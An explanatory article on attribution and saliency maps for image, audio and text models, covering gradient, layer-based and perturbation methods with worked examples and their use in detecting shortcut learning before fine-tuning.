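# Attribution maps for images, audio and text: using them to debug models and to choose what to fine-tune

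## What an attribution map shows

An attribution map scores each part of a single input by how much it contributed to one of a machine learning model's outputs. The parts may be the pixels of a photograph, short stretches of a recording, or the words of a sentence. Researchers also call these maps saliency maps or heatmaps, because they usually display the scores by colouring the input. Practitioners use them mainly to check whether a model reaches its answers for sensible reasons. The same kind of calculation can score parts of the model itself, which is called component attribution, and engineers use those scores to help decide which parts to retrain.

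*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) discusses attribution maps for an image classifier. The high scores fall on the dog in a photograph of a dog, but some fall on the ocean in a photograph of a sailboat. This may be harmless, since boats float on water, but a classifier that relies heavily on the water could fail on a boat parked on a trailer.

### Networks, gradients and fine-tuning

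A linear model is the simplest kind of model that learns from data. In Rudner and Toner's example, a linear model predicts a person's salary by multiplying age by one number, multiplying years of schooling by another, and adding the results. These multipliers are the model's parameters, and anyone can see what each one does.

A neural network also has parameters, most of them called weights, but it arranges them in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear step (such as replacing negative results with zero) and passes the results on. The first layer receives the brightness of each pixel, or a list of numbers for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. The last layer produces scores, one per class in an image classifier and one per possible next token in a language model. All of this arithmetic can be inspected,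 which is why Rudner and Toner think "black box" is not quite the right term. But it is hard to connect millions or billions of weights to anything a person would recognise, such as a dog's muzzle.

The gradient of a score with respect to the input has one entry per input number, giving the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) explain in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that gradient-based maps treat an input as important if a small change in it causes a big change in the output. Training uses the same calculus to compute how the model's error would change with each weight, then nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error.

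Fine-tuning continues this training from a network that has already learned something else, usually with far fewer examples. Engineers can let every weight change or freeze some at their existing values. The weights that can still change form the update set. Birchfield (2026) compares these options in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, lecture notes written largely by an AI model and accompanied by working code. The task was to tell cats from trucks after training on 15 photographs of each. A network trained from scratch averaged 63.6% accuracy. A network that had first learned to separate airplanes from automobiles reached 69.5% when only a new final layer could change, and 76.7% when the earlier layers could change too, in steps about thirty times smaller than the final layer's. Birchfield argues that larger steps would have fitted the network to those 30 photographs and erased what it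 had learned before. A much bigger network, pretrained on 1.2 million photographs and then frozen except for its final layer, reached 98.1%, but its pretraining had already included cats and several kinds of vehicle.

A network can also learn the wrong thing. In another of Birchfield's experiments, every training photograph of an automobile had a small white square in its top-left corner, and no photograph of a cat did. The model scored 98.0% on test photographs marked in the same way, but only 63.0% on clean ones, where random guessing would score about 50%. A model that had never seen the square scored 86.5% on the clean photographs. The square is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the intended task. In real data, watermarks and the quirks of a particular camera can also be shortcuts. The main reason to look at a map is that test accuracy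 can't reveal a shortcut if the test data contain it too.

### A map worked by hand

Suppose a model computes its score from three inputs as 2a + 0b − 1c. If a = 3, b = 5 and c = 1, the score is 5. The gradient is the list of multipliers, and multiplying each one by its input value gives that input's contribution to the score.

| Input part | Value | Gradient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 2 | 6 |
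| b | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The contributions add up to the score. The largest number in the input, b, contributes nothing, and c lowers the score. If a were 0, its gradient would still be 2, because raising a would still raise the score, but its contribution would be 0. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) distinguishes the gradient, which measures sensitivity, from gradient times input, which measures the effect of the input's actual value. Published heatmaps may show either, so a reader needs to know which. A contribution also depends on the value used for comparison. The contribution of a is 6 when a = 3 is compared with a = 0, but it would be 4 if the comparison were with a = 1.

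Deep networks do not compute a plain weighted sum. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, nevertheless start from a linear score like the one above, and then treat the deep network as if it were linear in the immediate neighbourhood of one image I:

S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b

Here w is the gradient of the class score S at that image, and b is a constant. The size of each entry of w is the score of the corresponding pixel. A different image gives a different w, so the map describes one decision, not the model as a whole.

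The approximation can fail badly even when a model has only one input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of the function 1 − e^(−5x). Raising x from 0 to 1 increases the output by about 0.993, nearly its full range. But the curve is almost flat at x = 1, where the gradient is only about 0.034, so a gradient map would score the input as almost irrelevant. Gradient times input gives the same score at x = 1, and Sarpong and Commey note that its scores add up to the change in output only for linear models. Much of the variety among map methods comes from attempts to fix this problem.

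### Influence and attention

An attribution map estimates how much each part of the input influences one chosen number, such as the score for "dog". A map for "cat" on the same photograph estimates influence on a different score. People often describe these heatmaps as showing "what the model attends to", which is imprecise because attention weights are an internal quantity of some networks, notably the transformers behind current language models. At each attention layer, such a network builds a new representation of a token by averaging vectors computed from other tokens, and the attention weights are the proportions in that average. Many image classifiers have no attention weights, yet gradient maps work just as well on them.

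In models that have attention weights, the weights describe only one point in the computation. Bastings and Filippova observe that the vector at one word's position may already contain information from other words by then, whereas most input-scoring methods take account of the whole path from input to output. A large weight can also fall on a vector that adds very little. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) shows this in the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B, where the first token of a text drew much of the attention but contributed little to the layer's output. The paper defines a token's contribution as its attention weight multiplied by the relative length of its vector and by how closely that vector lines up with the output. Cunningham and Cirone also ranked tokens in several ways and removed them according to each ranking in four language models. Raw attention weights were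 the worst at identifying which tokens mattered. Tokens that behave like the first one were exempt from removal, so the result does not depend on them.

### Faithful maps, plausible maps

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction, from plausible ones, which convince people. Birchfield's white square shows that an explanation can be faithful without being plausible. On marked photographs, Grad-CAM, a standard method for mapping image regions, placed its highest score inside the square every time for the model trained on the shortcut, and never for the model trained without it. A map that highlights an empty-looking corner instead of a car is implausible, but the accuracy figures confirm that the model trained on the shortcut depended on that corner. Most viewers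 would accept a map of the same decision that neatly outlined the car, even though it would be wrong about the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg say that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. People can't tell whether a map is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the map. Comparing a map with a rationale, which is a human annotation of the evidence that should decide the case, therefore measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey make the same point about images, where a map can match an object's outline perfectly while the model relies on something outside the object.

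A map's usefulness doesn't prove that it is faithful to how the model works, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and so will be inaccurate somewhere. In practice, a map should be judged on whether it is faithful enough for a particular model and task.

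When a map highlights the wrong evidence, the model may rely on that evidence or the map may misrepresent the model, and the picture looks the same either way. On Birchfield's clean photographs, which had no white square, Grad-CAM still put its highest score in the corner 92% of the time, and a plain gradient map did so 56% of the time. Birchfield concludes that the model still relied on that corner, not that the maps were faulty. This seems right, because a model that has learned to associate the square with automobiles would treat its absence as evidence for a cat. The heatmap alone could not have established this without the planted cue and a measured drop in accuracy.

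Some maps are themselves at fault. Sarpong and Commey report that one older method, guided backpropagation, draws much the same picture after random numbers replace the model's weights, so its highlights may owe little to anything the model learned. They also cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The methods disagree partly because they compute different things, so disagreement alone does not show which map is faulty. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that an imperfect explanation leaves its user with two things to troubleshoot instead of one. A bad map matters even more to someone about to retrain a model, because acting on it means correcting a fault the model does not have. Training a model until its map looks right may also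 change the map while the decision still rests on the old cue.

These risks determine the order of work. The engineer first computes a map and tests it in two ways. A randomisation test checks that the map changes when random weights replace the trained ones. A deletion test checks that deleting the highest-scored parts of the input changes the output more than deleting other parts. The engineer then looks across many examples for a bad decision rule that recurs, and corrects the model, perhaps through explanation-guided training, which uses rationales to steer what the model learns. Finally, the engineer verifies, on data where the old cue is absent or misleading, that the decisions themselves have changed. Before retraining begins, the engineer also has to choose where in the network to make the update. This section covers that choice last because it raises problems of its own.

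### What a map leaves out

Even a faithful map is only a list of scores, which cannot show how the parts of the input combine. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, x₁ × x₂. When both inputs equal 1, the output is 1. Gradient times input gives each input a score of 1, for a total of 2. A method that compares the input with (0, 0) and makes the scores add up to the change in output gives each a score of ½. The model ½x₁ + ½x₂ would get the same map, but if one input is set to 0, its output falls to ½, while the product falls to 0. The product's map also depends on the comparison point. With (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), it becomes (0, 1), which gives all the credit to the second input. Word pairs such as "not bad" raise the same problem in text, because each word's effect depends on the other.

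A map also does not show how the model uses the highlighted parts. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky with one map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and another of the evidence for "transverse flute". The two maps are nearly identical. They show that the dog's face mattered, but not why it counted more towards one label than the other. Readers cannot notice this problem if a paper includes only the map for the correct label. Rudner and Toner add that such maps do not help an observer understand what might have led to a different outcome.

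*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found much the same limit in an online experiment with users. The maps helped participants learn about some image features the network was sensitive to, but seemed to help them very little in predicting its output on new images.

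## Computing a map for an image model

Methods for scoring the parts of an image fall into three families. Gradient methods calculate how fast the model's output changes as each pixel changes. A second family, which includes Grad-CAM, also uses the activations inside the network's layers. Perturbation methods alter the image and run the model again to see how the output changes. The families differ in how much computation they need and, more importantly, in the kinds of errors they produce.

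### Gradient methods

The plain gradient takes the least computation of any map, with one forward and one backward pass. The engineer runs the image through the model, picks one class score, and works backwards through the layers to get the gradient of that score with respect to every pixel value. A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so it has three gradients. Simonyan and colleagues ignore the signs and use the largest of the three as the pixel's score.

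The result usually looks speckled, with high scores on pixels that seem random. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, consider two explanations. The scattered pixels may really matter to the network, or the gradient may fluctuate so sharply that its value at any one image means little. To look for fluctuations, they altered an image by amounts too small for a person to see. The model kept classifying it correctly, but the gradients for a single pixel changed a great deal. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image many times, compute a gradient map for each noisy copy, and average the maps:

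M(x) = (1/n) Σ ∂S(x + noise)/∂x

Here S is the class score and n is the number of copies. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel-value range worked well on their photographs, and they saw little change beyond 50 copies. With 50 copies, a SmoothGrad map takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain one. They judged the maps by eye, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness, and they accept that smoothing may sharpen maps for a reason other than the one they propose.

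Smoothing also does little for a function that has levelled off, like the curve 1 − e^(−5x) in the previous section. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give this example:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0. SmoothGrad is 0 too, unless the noise is large enough to push some of the noisy copies of x below 1.

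Sundararajan and colleagues propose integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. The baseline is an input that stands for the absence of evidence, such as a black image. The score of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

where t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, x′ = 0 and x = 2, so the line passes through the points 2t. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line, where 2t is below 1, and 0 on the rest. The integral is ½, and multiplying it by x − x′ = 2 gives a score of 1.

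That score equals f(2) − f(0) because integrated gradients satisfies completeness, which means that the scores for an input's features add up to the model's output at that input minus its output at the baseline. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness makes the size and sign of a score meaningful. Completeness does not guarantee that the method has divided the total correctly among the pixels, since other divisions would add up to the same total.

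Software replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Five points give 0.8 in the example, and 101 points give 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5% of the integral, although a translation model needed up to 1,000. To check for numerical error, they recommend comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output and adding points if the two differ.

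The typical failure of integrated gradients comes from the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). With a black baseline, this factor is 0 for a black pixel, so the pixel's score is exactly 0 however much the model relies on it. Gradient times input has the same problem when the software encodes black as 0. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background, which such a map can never highlight. They add that multiplying by the pixel values can make the photograph's edges appear in the map, which then looks sharper than the underlying gradients.

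### Methods that use internal layers

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each position. Later layers have coarser grids and respond to larger patterns, such as parts of objects. The fully connected layers that often follow them do not preserve position. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) therefore uses the last convolutional layer, as the best compromise between detecting meaningful patterns and keeping spatial detail.

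Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score y with respect to every cell of every feature map. It averages these gradients over the Z cells of map Aₖ to get one weight wₖ for that map. It then adds up the maps in proportion to their weights and sets negative totals to zero:

wₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(cell)

L = max(0, Σ wₖAₖ)

In this example, a layer has two feature maps, each on a 2 × 2 grid. The gradients for map 1 are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, which average 0.5. The gradients for map 2 are −0.1, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.2, which average −0.2.

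| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.2 × map 2 | Grad-CAM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Top right | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | −0.8 | 0 |

The top left cell scores highest because the pattern that favours the class is strongest there. The bottom right cell contains evidence against the class, which the last step hides. Software then stretches the grid over the image, which produces the smooth blobs in published heatmaps. In VGG, a classifier that Selvaraju and colleagues tested, the grid is 14 × 14, so each score covers a 16 × 16 pixel square of a 224 × 224 pixel image.

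Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, but averaging each feature map's gradient can hide features the model uses. If the gradient is 1 in one cell, −1 in another and 0 everywhere else, the average is 0 and the feature map drops out, although the model uses it in both places. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, point out that this matters most for small targets. A small lesion in a medical scan produces gradients in a narrow region, and averaging dilutes them with the background. A variant called HiResCAM avoids the problem by multiplying each cell's value by its own gradient. This makes no difference in networks that average each final feature map over the whole image before classifying, because the gradient there is the same in every cell.

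Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, go all the way back to the pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the class score, treats it as a quantity of "relevance", and shares it out one layer at a time. Each neuron passes its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

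Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the output of lower neuron j, wⱼₖ is the weight connecting it to upper neuron k, and R is relevance. Suppose two lower neurons output 2 and 1. One upper neuron has relevance 3 and weights of 1 and 1, so the contributions to it are 2 and 1, and it passes down relevances of 2 and 1. Another upper neuron has relevance 1 and weights of 1 and −1, so the contributions to it are 2 and −1, and it passes down relevances of 2 and −1. The lower neurons' total relevances are 4 and 0.

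The total is 4 in both layers, which is LRP's conservation property. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) compares this property to the laws of electrical circuits, because all the relevance that reaches a neuron flows on to the layer below. If conservation holds in every layer, the pixel scores add up to the class score.

The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the weights of the neuron with relevance 1 were 1 and −1.9, the contributions would be 2 and −1.9. Their sum is only 0.1, so the neuron would pass down 20 and −19. The ε-rule adds a small number to the denominator. With ε = 0.1, the neuron passes down 10 and −9.5, which are less extreme but add up to 0.5 instead of 1. The αβ-rule shares out the positive and negative contributions separately. It multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative ones by β, and *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding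 Deep Neural Networks* (2017) requires α − β = 1 so that the total stays the same. With α = 2 and β = 1, the neuron passes down 2 and −1. With α = 1 and β = 0, it passes down 1 and 0, which removes the evidence against the class. A γ-rule keeps all the contributions in one sum but gives extra weight to positive connections.

Engineers usually mix these rules. In one of its set-ups, *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses the ε-rule in the last few layers and α = 1, β = 0 in the others. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) says the method's main problem is that the rules have to be adjusted and mixed for each dataset. Some reasons for preferring a rule are also weak. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) favours α = 2, β = 1 partly because it gives "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps",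 which is an argument from plausibility.

A more basic limitation of LRP, which Sundararajan and colleagues show, is that two networks that compute exactly the same function can get different maps. This happens because the redistribution depends on how the network arranges its calculation, whereas gradients depend only on the function. Sundararajan and colleagues also say that LRP can give relevance to an input where the function is flat, but the basic rule fails to do this on their own example. At x = 2 the inner neuron, max(0, 1 − x), outputs 0, so the constant 1 gets all the relevance and x gets none. Sarpong and Commey list the related result that LRP with the ε-rule reduces to gradient times input in networks that have no such constants and simply replace negative values with zero.

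### Methods that perturb the input

Perturbation methods only require the ability to run the model. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered part of an image, recorded the classifier's output, moved the cover and repeated. A region's score is the drop in the class score when that region is covered. On a 224-pixel image, moving a 16-pixel square by its own width takes 196 runs, and moving it 8 pixels at a time takes 729. This takes far more computation than a gradient, but the scores are easy to interpret because each is a measured change in the output.

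Occlusion maps can still mislead. If a photograph contains two dogs, hiding either one may leave the "dog" score high, so both look unimportant on the map. A square much smaller than the object may hide too little to change the score. The square also adds a new object to the picture, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a score may drop after pixels change simply because the network never saw such an image in training.

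LIME divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and makes many copies of the image, each with a random selection of superpixels hidden. It runs the network on every copy, then fits a linear model that predicts the class score from which superpixels are visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each superpixel's score is its multiplier in the linear model. These scores describe the network only as well as the linear model fits it, and they can change with the division into superpixels or the random selection. Sundararajan and colleagues add that the copies may all lie in a region where the network's output is flat, and that the method takes a lot of computation when an image has many parts to score.

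SHAP's scores come from game theory. A part's score is the change in output when it joins the parts already visible, averaged over all the orders in which the parts could appear. These scores satisfy completeness, but they can divide the total differently from integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to x₁, because it is the smaller value along the whole line from the baseline to the input, while SHAP's method assigns ½ to each. They admit that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective.

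Exact SHAP scores can't be computed for pixels in practice. A 100 × 100 image has 10,000 pixels, too many to try every order of revealing them, so software samples some orders and usually scores larger regions. The user also has to choose what replaces a hidden region. Pieces of other photographs are easy to use but create unnatural images. Content that suits the visible part keeps the image realistic but requires a good model of what images look like. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods give the same scores only if the parts of the image are statistically independent, which the parts of a photograph never are.

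### What the user has to decide

The user first chooses which output to explain. Classifiers turn their raw class scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the score for "cat" falls. The raw score is therefore the better choice for mapping the model's evidence for "dog". Simonyan and colleagues had the same problem with probabilities when they generated images to represent a class, and they got clearer images by maximising the raw score.

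When a model misclassifies an image, a map that compares two classes is more useful than a map of one. If a model labels a husky as a wolf, maps for both labels may highlight the animal's face, as in Rudin's example. A map of the wolf score minus the husky score is more likely to show which parts of the image made the model prefer "wolf". Smilkov and colleagues similarly compute a map for each class, scale both to the same range and subtract one from the other. Scaling helps with display but discards how strong each map was, so for debugging it is safer to subtract the class scores before computing the map.

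Integrated gradients also needs a baseline image, and the perturbation methods need a filler for the regions they hide. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal of its own. They find that black gives cleaner edges than random noise. But black is a poor choice where darkness is evidence, as in a night scene or an X-ray. A uniform grey avoids that problem. A blurred copy keeps the broad colours and removes the detail, so it suits someone who wants to know which details mattered. If two reasonable baselines lead to different conclusions, the engineer should not rely on either map alone.

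For methods that use an internal layer, the choice of layer determines the map's resolution. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest adding a layer with a finer grid if the target covers fewer than about four cells of the current layer's grid. A tumour that covers 5% of a scan occupies about 2.5 cells of a 7 × 7 grid, but about 10 cells of a 14 × 14 grid. In their experiments, combining layers made the map's highest point fall on the target more often, by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and 1 point for the largest. These figures measure only plausibility, meaning agreement with human annotations, but the rule still matters for debugging because shortcuts such as watermarks are often small.

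Pixel-level maps can show finer detail than Grad-CAM maps, but they are noisier. Selvaraju and colleagues tried to combine the advantages of both by multiplying a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. But the fine detail in the result comes from guided backpropagation, whose maps barely depend on the trained weights, so it is better to use the coarse Grad-CAM map or a different pixel-level method.

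The last choice is whether to show the sign of each score. With integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion, a positive score means evidence for the class and a negative score means evidence against it, so there is good reason to show the sign. In a model that grades a diabetic eye disease, integrated gradients gave positive scores to the edges of lesions and negative scores to their interiors, a difference in sign that an unsigned map would not have shown. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of the lesion.

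The sign of a plain gradient instead shows whether brightening the pixel would raise the score. It can flip when a white ball on a dark background becomes a dark ball on a white one. Smilkov and colleagues therefore found absolute values clearer for ordinary photographs, but they found the signs useful for handwritten digits that are always white. Grad-CAM discards negative totals by default. Selvaraju and colleagues recover them by reversing the sign of the gradient to map regions whose removal would make the model more confident.

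### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a token, and processes the tokens with attention layers. ViT-B/16 uses 16-pixel patches, so a 224-pixel image becomes a 14 × 14 grid of 196 tokens. ViT-B/32 uses 32-pixel patches and produces only 49 tokens from the same image. Gradient methods work unchanged on vision transformers because they only need the gradient at the pixels.

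Vision transformers have no convolutional feature maps, so the engineer adapts Grad-CAM by arranging the patch tokens' vectors back into a grid and treating each vector dimension as one feature map. Many vision transformers predict the class from one extra token that does not correspond to any patch. In these models, the patch tokens no longer affect the prediction after the final attention layer, so their gradients there are zero and the engineer has to use an earlier point in the network.

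Some newer methods use attention directly. Attention rollout multiplies together the attention weights of successive layers, and LeGrad uses the gradient of the output with respect to the attention weights. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) cautions that such methods may under-represent the parts of the network outside attention. Perturbation methods for transformers usually hide or remove whole tokens, which gives one score per patch and a blocky map.

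Schinagl and colleagues compared several methods on ViT-B/16 with the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. The deletion score is the average class probability as a filler replaces the pixels, starting with the highest-scored, so lower is better. The insertion score is the average class probability as pixels are added to a blank or blurred image in the same order, so higher is better. The scores below are for maps that explain the class the model predicted, averaged over black, grey and blurred fillers.

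| Method | How it works | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Internal layer | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.369 | 0.251 |
| ViT-CX | Perturbs patches | 0.175 | 0.571 | 0.396 | 0.860 |
| LeGrad | Gradients of attention | 0.167 | 0.567 | 0.400 | 0.006 |
| MDA | Searches for the best patch order | 0.156 | 0.611 | 0.456 | 13.645 |
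| AHA | Separately trained network | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.473 | 0.016 |
| TIS | Removes sets of tokens | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.496 | 1.167 |
| AHA with three refinement steps | Separately trained network, adjusted to each image | 0.121 | 0.649 | 0.527 | 0.547 |

Grad-CAM did worst by a wide margin. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, it tied with HiResCAM as the best of the five existing methods in the comparison, so the problem seems to be applying it to transformers. LeGrad did slightly better than integrated gradients with a fraction of the computation, but only at the patch level.

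AHA, the method that Schinagl and colleagues propose, trains a second network to draw maps for a particular classifier. The training rewards good deletion and insertion scores, so part of AHA's lead on those scores comes from being trained on them. That part may be large. In a separate comparison on 5,000 images, AHA without refinement led TIS by 0.151 on insertion minus deletion, but by only 0.012 on ROAD, a related measure that fills removed regions in a way that leaks less information. AHA also trailed TIS on the full 50,000 photographs, where the fillers were different too, so the ranking of the best methods depends on the test.

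AHA is less practical for anyone about to change a model, because each new classifier needs its own map-drawing network, which took about 4.5 hours to train on four graphics processors. Schinagl and colleagues also tried reusing an old network. They fine-tuned a classifier on photographs in which a white circle marked every pair of sunglasses, and explained it with the network they had trained for the original classifier. The first map highlighted ordinary features of the class, and the circle appeared only as refinement steps adjusted the map to the new classifier. An engineer who skipped the refinement would not have seen that the classifier relied on the circle.

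### Choosing a first and a second method

For a convolutional network, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer is a good first method. A map from a finer layer is also worth computing if the suspected cue would cover fewer than about four cells. For a vision transformer, integrated gradients is a better start. It takes a quarter of a second, needs no training, produces pixel-level scores and allows the completeness check, though it is not the top performer in the table. LRP makes sense mainly for a team that already has well-tested rules for its type of network.

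The second method should come from a different family, because two gradient methods may agree only because they share a flaw. Occlusion is usually the best choice, and the computation is manageable if the engineer applies it only to the most important images. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on models that label every pixel of an image. Masking regions was best at finding the pixels that drove the output, while a gradient method was fastest and gave the most stable maps when the image changed slightly. A map that combined the two beat that gradient method on a deletion measure in all 17 runs.

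For debugging, it is better to keep the gradient-based and occlusion maps separate, because the differences between them are informative. If both highlight the same region, that region is a good candidate for further testing. If only the gradient-based map highlights it, another cue may be making up for the region when it is covered, and the engineer can cover both together. If only the occlusion map highlights it, the cover itself may have caused the drop in score, so the engineer should repeat the test with a different filler.

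## Computing a map for an audio model

To compute a map for an audio model, the engineer first has to decide which units of the audio to score. For an image model, the map uses the same pixels as the input image, so a person can lay the map over the image.

### Waveforms and spectrograms

A digital recording is a waveform, a list of air-pressure measurements (samples) taken thousands of times per second. Some models take the waveform as input, but many others take a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis, frequency along the other, and the energy in each cell shown as brightness. Software computes it by cutting the waveform into short overlapping windows and measuring the strength of each frequency in each window. A mel spectrogram merges neighbouring frequencies into bands that roughly follow human hearing.

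The calculations in the previous section work on both waveforms and spectrograms, but people struggle to read the resulting maps. A waveform map has one score per sample. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) displays a single spoken digit as 8,000 coloured points, and a reader can't pick out a vowel among them. A spectrogram map looks more like an image heatmap, but it is harder to interpret because sounds overlap. A bark adds its energy to the traffic noise in the same cells, whereas a dog in a photograph hides whatever is behind it. The dog's pixels also sit together, while a single sung note occupies many separate frequencies. *Listen to Interpret* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home monitor that detects an alarm. The user would learn much less from highlighted patches on a spectrogram than from hearing the alarm on its own.

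Some teams therefore listen to the recording as well as looking at the map. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026), annotators look at the spectrogram and a curve of integrated-gradients scores over time, and listen to the recording. They then label each cue, for example as a breath, a silence, channel noise or "unclear".

The map can use a different form from the model's input. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) places a Fourier transform, which converts a waveform into frequencies, and its inverse in front of a waveform model. The two steps cancel out, so the model's output stays the same, but stopping LRP between them gives a score for each frequency. These scores can then be compared with those of a model that takes frequencies as input.

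### Spoken digits and speaker sex

*Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals* (Becker, Ackermann and colleagues, 2018) tested both waveform and spectrogram inputs on AudioMNIST, a dataset it introduced. AudioMNIST has 30,000 recordings of 60 people, who each said the digits 0 to 9 fifty times. The networks learned to identify either the digit or the speaker's sex, and were tested on speakers who weren't in the training data. To balance the sexes, the second task used all 12 women in the dataset and 12 of the 48 men.

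| Network | Input | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, an image classifier design | 227 × 227 spectrogram | 95.8% | 95.9% |
| AudioNet | Waveform of 8,000 samples | 92.5% | 91.7% |

Becker and colleagues made the maps with LRP. On the same spectrogram, the digit network and the sex network relied on different areas. Most of the relevance for sex lay at low frequencies, which suggested that the network used the pitch of the voice and its first harmonics. To test this, Becker and colleagues rescaled the frequency axis of the test spectrograms by 1.5 or 0.66, so that men's pitch roughly matched women's and the reverse. Accuracy fell to 20.3%, so the network named the opposite sex about 80% of the time. Damage to the input alone would have pushed accuracy towards 50%, so this is strong evidence that the network relied on where the frequencies lay. Rescaling also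 moves the resonances of the vocal tract, which differ between men and women too, so the test does not show that the network used pitch specifically. They could not easily connect the digit maps to particular speech sounds.

In the waveform network, the highest scores seemed to fall on the loudest samples. Zeroing 1% of the samples reduced digit accuracy from 92.5% to 92% when they were chosen at random, to 85% when they were the loudest, and to 77% when they had the highest LRP scores. Zeroing a loud sample also adds a click to the recording, which may account for part of the drop. Clicks cannot easily explain why zeroing the samples with the highest LRP scores lowered accuracy more, since the loudest samples should produce the biggest clicks.

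### Scoring segments and separated sources

Larger parts of a recording are easier to interpret than single samples or spectrogram cells. Mishra, Sturm and Dixon (2017), in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Music Content Analysis*, adapted LIME to score these larger parts and called the result SLIME. The user cuts the recording by time, frequency or both, and SLIME scores each piece as LIME scores the superpixels of an image.

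They applied SLIME to two systems that detect singing in one-second excerpts. One was a decision tree, which was right 71.4% of the time, and the other was a random forest, which combines many trees and was right 76.3% of the time. SLIME cut each excerpt into ten segments, numbered 0 to 9. Both systems correctly detected singing in the two excerpts below, where the singing lasted only 0.4 seconds.

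| Segments with singing | Decision tree's top three | Random forest's top three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 6, 5, 3 | 0, 2, 6 |
| 6 to 9 | 0, 4, 6 | 6, 9, 8 |

In both excerpts, two of the tree's top three segments contained only instruments. Mishra and colleagues suspected that the tree was responding to the onset of instrumental notes. The suspicion is reasonable, but two excerpts are too few to confirm it. A direct test would be to add such onsets to music without singing and check whether the tree then detected a voice.

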